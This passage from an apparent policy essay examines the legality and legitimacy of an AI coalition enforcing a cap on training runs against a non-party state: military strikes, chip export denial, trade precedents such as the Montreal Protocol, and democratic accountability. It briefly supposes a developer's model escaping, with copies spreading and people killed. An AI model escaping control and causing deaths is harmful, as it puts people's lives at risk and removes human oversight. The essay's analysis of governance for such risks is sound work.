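The coalition would probably rely on the last condition, since nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. But the other two conditions assume an adversary that intends to attack, and N does not. If D's model escaped and killed people, N would bear some responsibility for a terrible accident, but it would not have carried out an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The superintelligence draft's claim of self-defence therefore stretches the law further than the disputed doctrine of preventive war, which at least concerns future attacks.

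The coalition might instead plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a stranded Liberian tanker, to limit an oil spill, and no government protested. But the crew had left, the ship lay in international waters and the oil was already escaping. Necessity also cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression.

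In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, says he doesn't think states have acquired a new right of "forcible counterproliferation", because nearly all states would have to accept an exception to a peremptory rule. He accepts that other governments may excuse a few unlawful uses of force, and suggests NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as a possible example. For Gill, this requires that a negotiated settlement be practically impossible and that the force go no further than the emergency demands. Being excused in this way may be the best the coalition could hope for in case C, and it would first have to make N a serious offer.

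### Article XII of the superintelligence draft

Before taking Protective Actions under Article XII, a party needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting activities aimed at superintelligence, or imminently intends to. This is a weaker standard than the one in the Trail case, and the draft's presumption that any run above the cap is aimed at superintelligence weakens it further. Nobody would have to show that the run had even a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

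Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and other urgent situations, a party must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Each party can decide for itself that it is time to act, without waiting for the Security Council's answer or getting prior approval from the coalition's own Executive Council.

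The permitted measures, up to and including military strikes, have limits. Parties must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use an action as a pretext for changing a regime, seizing resources or taking territory. An action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, someone verifies that the hardware has been surrendered or destroyed, or the acting party decides that the threat is over.

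The acting party must also publish a statement when the action begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, name the activities and assets targeted, and set out the conditions under which the party will stop. N would then have definite terms to comply with, and outsiders could more easily notice if the attack went beyond its stated aim. The draft doesn't require the party to publish its evidence, which N and other governments would need to judge whether the attack was justified.

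The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions against the responsible party or require that party to give up AI hardware. But the Council decides by consensus, so if the United States or China bombed D's data centre, the Council could not condemn the attack without the attacker's agreement. Other parties may raise concerns about misuse, but the draft gives N, as a non-party, no way to start a complaint. An independent panel that heard N's case before any action would be a much better safeguard, at least when time allowed.

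### Why the parties cannot define aggression away

In paragraph 8 of Article XII, the parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. A party has arguably consented to such actions on its own territory, though lawyers dispute how far a state can consent in advance to being attacked. N has made no such promise. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations, including the duty not to attack N, prevail over their duties under other treaties.

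If the strike was an armed attack and the coalition had no valid claim of self-defence, N could lawfully defend itself and ask its allies for help. Paragraph 8 would stop the parties from treating that response as justified, but it wouldn't bind N or any ally outside the coalition.

As D'Alessandra explains, each state also owes the duty not to commit aggression to the international community as a whole, not only to the victim. When a state commits aggression, every other state has a duty not to assist it, not to recognise its results as lawful, and to cooperate through lawful means to end it. If a Protective Action was in fact aggression, a party's promise to call it something else would not release that party from these duties.

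### The precedents

Scher and colleagues cite three episodes in which states used force or sabotage to stop weapons programmes. In the first, the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm after the 1991 Gulf War and sent inspectors to supervise. Iraq obstructed them, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox. They argued that Iraq's violations had revived the Council's earlier authorisation of force. Russia and China rejected this because the Council had not voted for a new attack. Even if the American and British argument was sound, it depended on Council resolutions that bound Iraq, and no such resolution binds N.

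Stuxnet was a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, but neither has officially accepted responsibility. Stuxnet shows that sabotage can do limited physical damage without starting a war. It is a poor legal precedent, because a state that conceals an act makes no claim that the act was lawful. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of the law on cyber warfare, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed over whether it amounted to an armed attack.

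The strikes on Iran in June 2025 are the closest precedent, because Israel and the United States openly attacked a programme that they said might produce a weapon. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Milanovic judged the 2025 attack "almost certainly illegal". The law professor Adil Haque, in Just Security's *Indefensible*, called it plainly unlawful because Iran had no nuclear weapon and American intelligence did not think Iran had decided to build one. Gill agreed that the strikes were not self-defence and noted that talks with Iran were continuing. Scholars who signed a petition published by Völkerrechtsblog also rejected preventive self-defence as a legal basis.

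Other lawyers were more sympathetic. Schmitt thought both sides had a plausible case. He argued that Iran's leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction, so Iran should bear the risk that Israel believed them. He would also give a state more leeway when its survival is at stake. In *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, published by Just Security, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany defended the attack as an escalation in a conflict that had already begun. But they accepted that, outside such a conflict, force against a threat that is not imminent is probably unlawful.

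Neither defence would help the coalition much against N. Schmitt's point about survival would apply if the danger from D were real, but N has threatened nobody, is not at war with the coalition and has broken no treaty on AI. Iran, by contrast, had duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the day before the attack the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its obligations to inspectors.

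The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. D'Alessandra found no evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* reports a consensus among international lawyers that this was a war of aggression. It responds to Shany and Cohen, who had suggested that the mild reaction of some Western governments showed dissatisfaction with existing law. If many more governments shared that view, the two states' legal position might improve, but the view is far from the near-universal acceptance that Gill requires.

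The aftermath also shows how strikes can go wrong. The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. But inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where that plant is. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the agency has also been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the end of March, the second war had killed nearly 2,000 people across the region, and Iran had retaliated against countries that took no part in it, including Kuwait and Qatar. A strike on D could go wrong in the same way. It might destroy the data centre but leave copies of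 the model elsewhere, and N might move its remaining chips to places the coalition could not find.

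## Denying chips and markets to non-parties

Refusing to sell chips to State N is far less dangerous than bombing its data centres, and many people would say that the coalition may refuse whether or not N has agreed to its rules. States decide for themselves what they sell and to whom, and on this view N is like a customer whom a shop declines to serve.

International law partly supports denying chips and markets to non-parties. When Nicaragua complained about an American trade embargo, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit". But the Court made an exception for states that have promised to trade, and it found that the embargo violated a friendship treaty the two countries had concluded in 1956.

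The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed not to ban exports or imports except on listed grounds, including essential security interests. In December 2022 China used these rules to challenge American controls on chips, and the United States replied that WTO judges may not review decisions about national security. A WTO panel had rejected that position in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. But the WTO's appeals body stopped working later that year, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. If N is a member, the coalition needs the security exception to justify a ban, and N has little chance of getting a final ruling on whether the exception applies.

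### When refusing to trade becomes coercion

A lawful refusal can still be coercive. A landlord who tells a tenant to vote for his brother or lose the flat when the lease ends may be within his legal rights, but he is plainly pressuring her. Philosophers often decide such cases by asking whether someone who rejects the proposal ends up worse off than some baseline. If so, the proposal is a threat, and if not, it is an offer. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) showed how much the answer depends on which baseline is used.

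One baseline is what N would have had without the agreement. Suppose N's companies buy 50,000 AI chips a year, and the parties stop all sales until N accepts the cap. By this baseline, that is a threat, because N would lose a great deal of trade by refusing. Offering N something new would not be a threat. Scher and colleagues hope to attract members with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state that turned down a security guarantee it had never had would be no worse off than before.

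Another baseline is what N is owed. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. Compared with what the slave expects, this is an offer, but he is owed a life without beatings, so it is a threat. By this standard the coalition's conduct looks much less like a threat, because nobody owes N advanced chips in general. The parties do owe it the chips its companies have already paid for and whatever they promised in trade treaties. They arguably also owe its people access to food and medicine.

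It also matters whether N has a real alternative. If one supplier refuses to sell to it, N can go to another, unless all the suppliers have agreed to refuse. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the companies controlling the advanced chip supply chain are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five acted together, N could not buy the best chips anywhere. It could still use older chips and other countries' models, so it would not be denied a necessity. That could change if access to advanced AI became as necessary to a modern economy as electricity.

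So the coalition's refusal counts as a threat on the first baseline but mostly not on the second, and N has few alternatives. Coercion is sometimes justified, so the refusal may still be justified, but the coalition needs a better reason than its members' ownership of the chips.

A party has a justification for refusing to sell chips to a non-party if they would be used for the activity it considers dangerous. A shopkeeper may refuse to sell petrol to a man she suspects of planning arson, even if she is wrong about him and the nearest other petrol station is a day's drive away, because she is declining to take part. Refusing to sell him bread until he gave up his plan would be different, because she would be using his hunger as leverage. Similarly, withholding the chips a developer needs for a large training run keeps the parties from contributing to the run, whereas withholding the non-party's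 wheat imports puts pressure on people who have nothing to do with it.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals such as CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is the most successful treaty that restricts trade with outsiders. Its trade clause, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990 and exports to them from 1 January 1993. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals. The original wording, also published by UNEP, already contained the trade bans, so governments knew from the beginning that staying out would restrict their trade in these chemicals.

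Several features made the ban easier for outsiders to accept. It covered only the harmful chemicals and some products containing them. The limits on technology exports exempted technology for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes. Most importantly, the ban was meant to punish pollution rather than the refusal to sign, so paragraph 8 let a non-party keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it complied fully with the rules and had submitted the data to prove it. The parties applied that paragraph to Colombia in 1992, a year before it joined, in a decision listed alongside UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*.

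Developing countries also had ten more years to phase out the chemicals, and in 1990 the rich parties agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and the parties promised a further $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Protocol when it opened. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and the parties have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals they regulated. The economist Scott Barrett attributes much of this success to the trade ban, because it removed the advantage of staying outside and selling to everyone else. South Korea, an exporter of electronics and cars, is often cited as having joined for this reason. China and India had large home markets and less to fear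 from a ban, so the money probably mattered more to them.

The Protocol required its parties to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible because the finished goods carried no trace of the chemicals. Trager and colleagues' proposal to ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries would have the same problem on a far larger scale.

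### Nuclear exports and India

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article III, parties may export nuclear material and equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply to that material. At first, a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor by accepting inspections of that reactor alone, whatever it did at its other facilities.

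In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India refused, and for years it had trouble obtaining uranium and reactors.

In September 2008 the group's 45 members exempted India after heavy American lobbying. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on testing, but it kept its weapons and did not join the treaty. Pakistan, also a non-party with nuclear weapons, wanted a similar arrangement but did not get one.

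The treaty has about 190 parties, and only four states have never joined. This is an impressive record, though security guarantees from allies probably explain a good part of it. The exemption is harder to defend. It gave India, a large country that the United States wanted as a partner, much of what the treaty had promised to states that gave up nuclear weapons, although it arguably also brought more of India's reactors under inspection. An AI coalition that relaxed its chip controls for important outsiders would give smaller ones good reason to doubt that the controls were ever about safety.

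Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless it participated in an international AI agency and complied with the agency's safeguards. A state could regain access by coming into compliance. The restriction would be narrow, since Belfield and co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made would be covered. Belfield expects critics to call the agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have called the nuclear treaty, and thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

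### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force goes further than either treaty, because it judges states against standards they never had to accept. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are not a treaty, and it has only about 40 members, but it assesses nearly every country. In 2000 and 2001 it examined 47 countries and territories outside its membership and listed 23 as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and Nauru. Banks elsewhere began to treat business with the listed places as risky, and for a few of those places, members told their banks to take extra measures.

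By October 2006 all 23 had changed their laws enough to leave the list, and Russia had become a member. A later "grey list" of countries with weaknesses has worked similarly. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being placed on the grey list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

This very large penalty falls on honest businesses and on families who depend on money from relatives abroad, as well as on launderers. Countries may also pass new laws without reducing money laundering, which is hard to measure. The early process was especially unfair because the members examined only outsiders. The organisation has since put its own members on the grey list, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, which makes its judgments easier to accept.

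### What the shrimp rulings require

The closest thing to a legal test of fairness to outsiders comes from a dispute about shrimp. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets unless the nets have a device that lets them escape. The United States required its own boats to use the device, and from 1989 it banned shrimp imports from countries without comparable rules. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization that the United States was dictating their fishing policies.

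In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may make access to its market depend on how foreigners catch their shrimp, even though the complainants had not agreed to the American policy. But it ruled against the way the United States had applied the law. The ruling implies that a measure of this kind should meet several conditions:

- An exporting country may use a different method if it works as well. The United States had demanded essentially its own programme, and had even refused shrimp caught with the device if the country of origin lacked certification.
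- The importing country must make a serious effort to negotiate with all the countries affected. The United States had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four complainants.
- Countries should get similar time and help to adapt. Some Caribbean countries had three years, while the complainants had about four months.
- Each country should get a hearing and written reasons for the decision.

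The United States revised its rules to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the law again, arguing that the ban could not continue without an agreement. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement, because otherwise any one country could have vetoed the measure.

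This is a sensible middle position between requiring N's consent and ignoring it. The rulings may not bind the coalition directly, because they concern the WTO's exception for conserving natural resources, and the security exception has no matching fairness clause. They still fit well as a moral standard. The Montreal Protocol would pass, but the superintelligence draft would fail the first condition because it presumes against selling chips to any non-party, even one with equally strict rules of its own.

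### American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its latest rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

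According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At full speed, that many chips could train D's model in about eleven weeks. The control also continues after the sale. If a data centre in Brazil bought its chips outright and later wanted to rent more than this amount of computing to a Chinese company, it would need American permission.

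Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require licences, because the Bureau thinks chips are likely to leak from there to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. The Bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using the country to get around other countries' laws, and was discussing the details with the United States.

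Many of the chips in question are made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* apply American export law to an advanced chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept this provision worldwide for advanced chips.

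The right to refuse trade does not obviously cover an American rule that stops a Taiwanese company from selling a chip to a buyer in N, because the United States is not a party to that sale. The United States can reply that it could have refused to sell the factory its tools, so it may attach conditions to them. This reply is convincing if the factory knew the conditions when it bought the tools, but much less so if the rule came later. A coalition could avoid the problem by having each producing country control its own exports. If Taiwan voluntarily accepted the coalition's rules, Taiwanese law could stop the sale, and no other government would have to claim authority over a Taiwanese factory.

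China called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The jurisdiction complaint has some force because the rules cover foreign-made chips and data centres in other countries. The coercion complaint is weaker if it means only that China cannot buy American chips, since the United States does not owe a rival its best technology. The warnings to other countries look more coercive because import restrictions could affect trade unrelated to chips.

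### Safety or an economic lead

The Bureau justifies its controls on security grounds, saying that advanced AI could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. These concerns are serious, but they are mainly about which country has powerful AI. The coalition worries that such AI might be dangerous whoever builds it. If the United States were acting on that concern, it would probably also limit its own developers and let other countries earn access by adopting safety measures.

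No American rule caps the size of training runs. The exemption for American companies in Malaysia or Brazil may make sense if the worry is that chips will end up in China, but a dangerous model is no safer when an American company develops it. A Chinese company cannot get the best chips by showing that its models are safe.

The rules for somewhat weaker chips also show an economic motive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which refers to the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", made it easier from January to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse to license these sales. Sellers must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in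 the United States. Some conditions, such as checks on who uses the chips, are about security. But according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the chips would presumably also face a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States for the required tests, which would raise money without making the chips any safer.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, also says that the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". A government may lawfully pursue military and commercial advantages, and CoCom did much the same during the Cold War. But N would be right not to treat the present controls as a precedent for a safety regime.

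An earlier American plan was somewhat closer to one. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that some companies could have obtained general permission to build data centres in specified locations. The rule's security conditions gave foreign buyers a way to qualify, though the rule also ranked countries largely by their closeness to the United States. Industry and American allies protested, the government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repealed it.

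The same chip ban would mean something different if the superintelligence coalition imposed it. The United States and China would have given up large training runs themselves, so it would be hard to accuse them of keeping N out of a race they were still in. But they would still have a lead to protect, because they would start with more chips and more advanced models than anyone else. N could reasonably ask them to share the benefits of those models as a sign of good faith.

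### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union controls access to its market of about 450 million people rather than the supply of chips. Article 2 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that sells an AI system or general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies when the output of their system is used in the Union. If a recruitment agency in N used an AI system to rank job applicants for a French employer, the Act could apply to the agency even though its computers were in N. This resembles the effects doctrine, but the use of the output in the Union is a much closer connection than a general danger.

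The Act does not forbid large training runs. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. D's model was trained with half that amount, so if D sold it in Europe, D would normally have only the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models. These include documenting the model and having a policy on European copyright law, even if the training took place elsewhere. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

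This is mild compared with the baselines. D has no right to sell in Europe on better terms than European companies get, and it can sell elsewhere. The Act imposes no obligations on N's government and does not punish N's other companies for what D does. It can still have considerable reach in practice, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model to European standards than to train two.

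The Act is also hard to explain as a way to protect an economic lead, since the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. Its heaviest duties therefore fall mainly on foreign developers, and a suspicious government might see an attempt to slow them down. But Mistral, the leading French developer, has to follow the same rules. Some duties, such as those on copyright, have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the Act as a whole is better described as consumer and rights protection with a safety component.

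### Verdicts on cases B and C

In case B, where D trains its model in N on chips from parties, the coalition may, without N's consent, refuse to sell D more advanced chips. It would be declining to supply the means for something it believes is dangerous and holding D to the same limit as its own companies. It could also keep D's model off its markets on the same terms as any model above the cap.

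Refusing chips to all of N's companies is harder to justify. A hospital in N that wants chips to analyse scans is not training a frontier model. The coalition could reasonably fear that D will get hold of the chips if N does nothing to prevent it, but N should then have a way to remove that fear. The coalition could sell chips for use in facilities that inspectors can visit, as the nuclear treaty originally allowed for single reactors. It could also adopt a clause like the Montreal Protocol's, letting a non-party with equally effective controls trade like a member. If N refused both, its other companies would be denied chips partly because of their own government's choice.

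The coalition should not take back what it has already sold. Belfield mentions chip features that could allow remote enforcement, which might let a coalition switch off D's existing chips from abroad. If D had agreed to this when it bought the chips, it would have little ground to object. Otherwise the coalition would be disabling D's property, which is closer to sabotage than to refusing a sale and needs the same justification as sabotage.

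In case C, the parties supply nothing that contributes to the training run, but they could still cut off N's other trade, such as its oil exports or its access to foreign banks. This would be coercion on nearly any baseline, since it would take away trade that N already had, possibly in breach of promises. It would also hurt people with no part in D's project. The right to refuse trade is not enough to justify that. The coalition would have to show that D's run was dangerous enough to warrant the harm, as it would before a strike, although sanctions that spared food and medicine would need less evidence than a strike would.

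Relying heavily on chip denial in case B may also produce more of case C. Belfield acknowledges that export controls encourage countries to build their own supply chains, though in 2024 such supply chains seemed years if not decades away. A state that can buy chips under inspection has less reason to spend billions making its own, and as long as it keeps buying, the coalition can keep inspecting it and retains leverage over it.

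## Democratic accountability to people outside the agreement

If State N buys its chips under inspection, the coalition can check on N without anyone in N being able to check on it. A doctor in N whose hospital loses access to chips cannot vote against the officials in Washington and Beijing who decided this, and may never learn their reasons. Even if the coalition has the right to refuse the sale, it has power over people who cannot hold it accountable.

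Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into three parts. Officials must have standards to meet, and other people must have the information to judge whether officials met them and the power to penalize those who didn't. A mayor is accountable to a town if the law limits spending, the accounts are public and voters can remove him. If he keeps the accounts secret, the vote does much less to hold him accountable, because voters can't easily tell whether he overspent.

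An institution can also be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors. Giving those donors more control would not help the people affected by the Bank's decisions. So whether the coalition is accountable enough depends on whom it should answer to.

### Those affected and those subjected

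According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin defends a broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He points out that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is made. Suppose N's citizens vote on whether developer D may train its model. The model may endanger everyone if they vote yes, but it endangers nobody abroad if they vote no. Goodin therefore extends the principle to everyone a decision might affect, and accepts that this could give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Since that is hardly practical, he also considers substitutes, such as making a country compensate outsiders it harms.

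Being affected by a decision does not always entitle people to vote on it. Robert Nozick pointed out that when several men propose to the same woman, her choice may affect all of them deeply, but it is still hers to make. The stakes may also be unequal. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, notes that Christiano's theory treats a law as illegitimate if states had equal votes on it but unequal stakes. A global vote on the cap would have this problem, because a catastrophe might kill everyone, but the burden of preventing it would fall mostly on people in N who work for D or hope to benefit from its models.

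The all-subjected principle is narrower, because it gives a say only to the people a decision rules or coerces. Arash Abizadeh used it in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) to argue that a democracy may not close its borders by a vote of its citizens alone. Border guards threaten foreigners as well as citizens with force, so foreigners should be able to take part in justifying the policy.

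David Miller replied in 2010 that border controls usually prevent people from doing something rather than coercing them. A robber dictates what his victim must do, while a guard who turns a traveller away removes one option and leaves many others. Miller thought prevention needed good reasons but did not entitle the traveller to a vote. Abizadeh answered that a threat of force is coercive even if it leaves many options open.

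Miller's distinction fits the refusal to sell chips fairly well. It seems too generous to let the distinction also excuse a threat to bomb D's data centre on the grounds that D could still train smaller models. The coalition would be telling D what it may do in N, whereas a border guard keeps a traveller out of the guard's own country.

In case C, the two principles disagree about who should have a say:

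| People | D's training run: all-affected | D's training run: all-subjected | The coalition's threat to bomb: all-affected | The coalition's threat to bomb: all-subjected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In N | Yes | Yes, under N's law | Yes | Yes |
| In the coalition's countries | Yes, if the run might harm them | No | Yes | Yes, as citizens of the states making the threat |
| In poor states with no developer | Yes, if the run might harm them | No | Yes, if the strike or the run might harm them | No |

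The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, so N cannot complain about the coalition's closed meetings while it licenses D in closed meetings of its own. The all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a decision rules, better supports N's complaint, because the coalition would rule people in N by threatening them, whereas N does not rule anyone abroad by licensing D.

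The difference matters most for people in countries such as Malawi. A Malawian farmer would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, and might also lose if the cap delayed a malaria drug. Yet neither N nor the coalition is likely to threaten her with force, so the all-subjected principle gives her no say. The coalition could then ignore her simply because her country has no data centre to attack, which is a poor reason. It seems better to use both principles for different purposes. People at risk from a decision should at least have someone present their interests and be told the reasons for the outcome. People threatened with force have a stronger claim and should get a hearing beforehand and a way to challenge the decision.

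### A court that answers to somebody else's public

Morris raised the same problem about the International Criminal Court in *The Democratic Dilemma of the International Criminal Court* (2002). The court's member states elect its judges and prosecutor and can amend its statute. A French voter who dislikes the court's work can at least press the French government to act, but an American has no such channel because the United States is not a member. When the court tries an American for carrying out the policy of an elected government, it exercises public power over someone whose fellow citizens had no part in creating or supervising the court. Morris calls this a dilemma because the court protects human rights, which supporters of democracy also value.

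Casey and Rivkin add that the court alone decides whether a country's own institutions have failed to act, and that no member's constitution limits how the court uses its power. A government that disagrees has no higher body to appeal to.

One reply is that people often live under laws they had no part in making. Struett (2005), in *The Transformation of State Sovereign Rights and Responsibilities Under the Rome Statute*, points out that foreigners are already subject to the laws of the state they are in. This reply works in case A but not in case C, because D's engineers stayed at home.

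Glasius (2012), in *Do International Criminal Courts Require Democratic Legitimacy?*, argues that if democracy requires the consent of the affected population, it favours jurisdiction based on territory over jurisdiction based on the suspect's nationality. This answers the American official John Bolton, who had called it a democratic deficit that the International Criminal Court can try people because of where a crime took place. When soldiers burn villages, the people who live there have more at stake than the soldiers' compatriots. The coalition could make the same argument about the possible victims of D's model, but the victims and the harm in the court's cases are known, while N denies that D's model has any victims or does any harm.

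Glasius also distinguishes three demands critics make of international courts: to inform local people, to hold a dialogue with them, and to obtain their consent before starting work. Courts can find it hard even to inform people. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, set up in 1993, did not translate its judgments into the region's languages until 1999. Glasius finds no sound basis for demanding consent, but she thinks courts should communicate with the societies they serve and help restore order and legal security there.

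That conclusion is reasonable for a court trying people for massacres, since judges should not acquit or convict according to local opinion. It does not help the coalition's Executive Council much, because the Council would decide how much risk the world should take for better medicine or faster growth. Democracies normally leave such choices to people whom voters can remove.

Other defenders look at what the court achieves. Mayerfeld, in *The Democratic Legacy of the International Criminal Court*, sees it as a way to strengthen democracy and help it spread. deGuzman and Kelly, in *The International Criminal Court Is Legitimate Enough to Deserve Support*, argue that the limits on its jurisdiction do not make it unworthy of support. An institution may deserve support without being fully democratic, but the coalition would need its own evidence that it deserves support.

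### A standard for institutions without voters

Buchanan and Keohane reject the demand that everyone in the world elect any institution that governs them all, because the conditions for global democracy do not exist. There is no worldwide public that regularly debates common problems, and a federation built from existing states would include many dictatorships. They propose a less demanding standard, meant for people to share even if they disagree about justice.

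They begin with a strong presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. This is not enough by itself, because democracies tend to neglect foreigners and most officials work far from any voter. So the institution should also meet three substantive tests:

- Minimal moral acceptability: it must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence.
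- Comparative benefit: it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct must not depart badly from its own procedures and goals.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes these tests, because insiders control the information. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller will not let a mechanic inspect the car. An institution must therefore give public reasons for its important decisions and release information that independent groups can check. It must also let people contest its goals and who holds it to account. Campaign groups, scientists and journalists can then combine information that officials would prefer to keep separate, and national parliaments can act on it.

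Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two of the three tests and still be legitimate if the alternative to it were grim enough, no acceptable substitute existed, and the institution had the means and the will to improve. This exception probably gives the coalition its best argument, which is that no alternative is grimmer than extinction, so the world should tolerate an imperfect Council.

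### What AI adds

Research on these questions for AI is recent. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observed that political scientists had studied uses of AI more than the emerging global rules for it. Eva Erman and her co-author Markus Furendal, both of Stockholm University, have since written most directly about democratic legitimacy.

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence: Some Normative Concerns* (2022), Erman and Furendal assumed that global AI governance should be at least minimally democratic and fair. They noted that much of it then consisted of non-binding ethics guidelines from transnational bodies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they criticised judging AI governance only by its outcomes. They argued that legitimacy also depends on how decisions are made.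 If they are right, the coalition could wrong the people it ruled even if it prevented a catastrophe.

Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, say that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. They add that what this requires depends on why people value democracy. A council of independent experts might satisfy someone who values democracy for producing sensible decisions, but however good the experts were, it would not satisfy someone who values democracy for treating people as equals.

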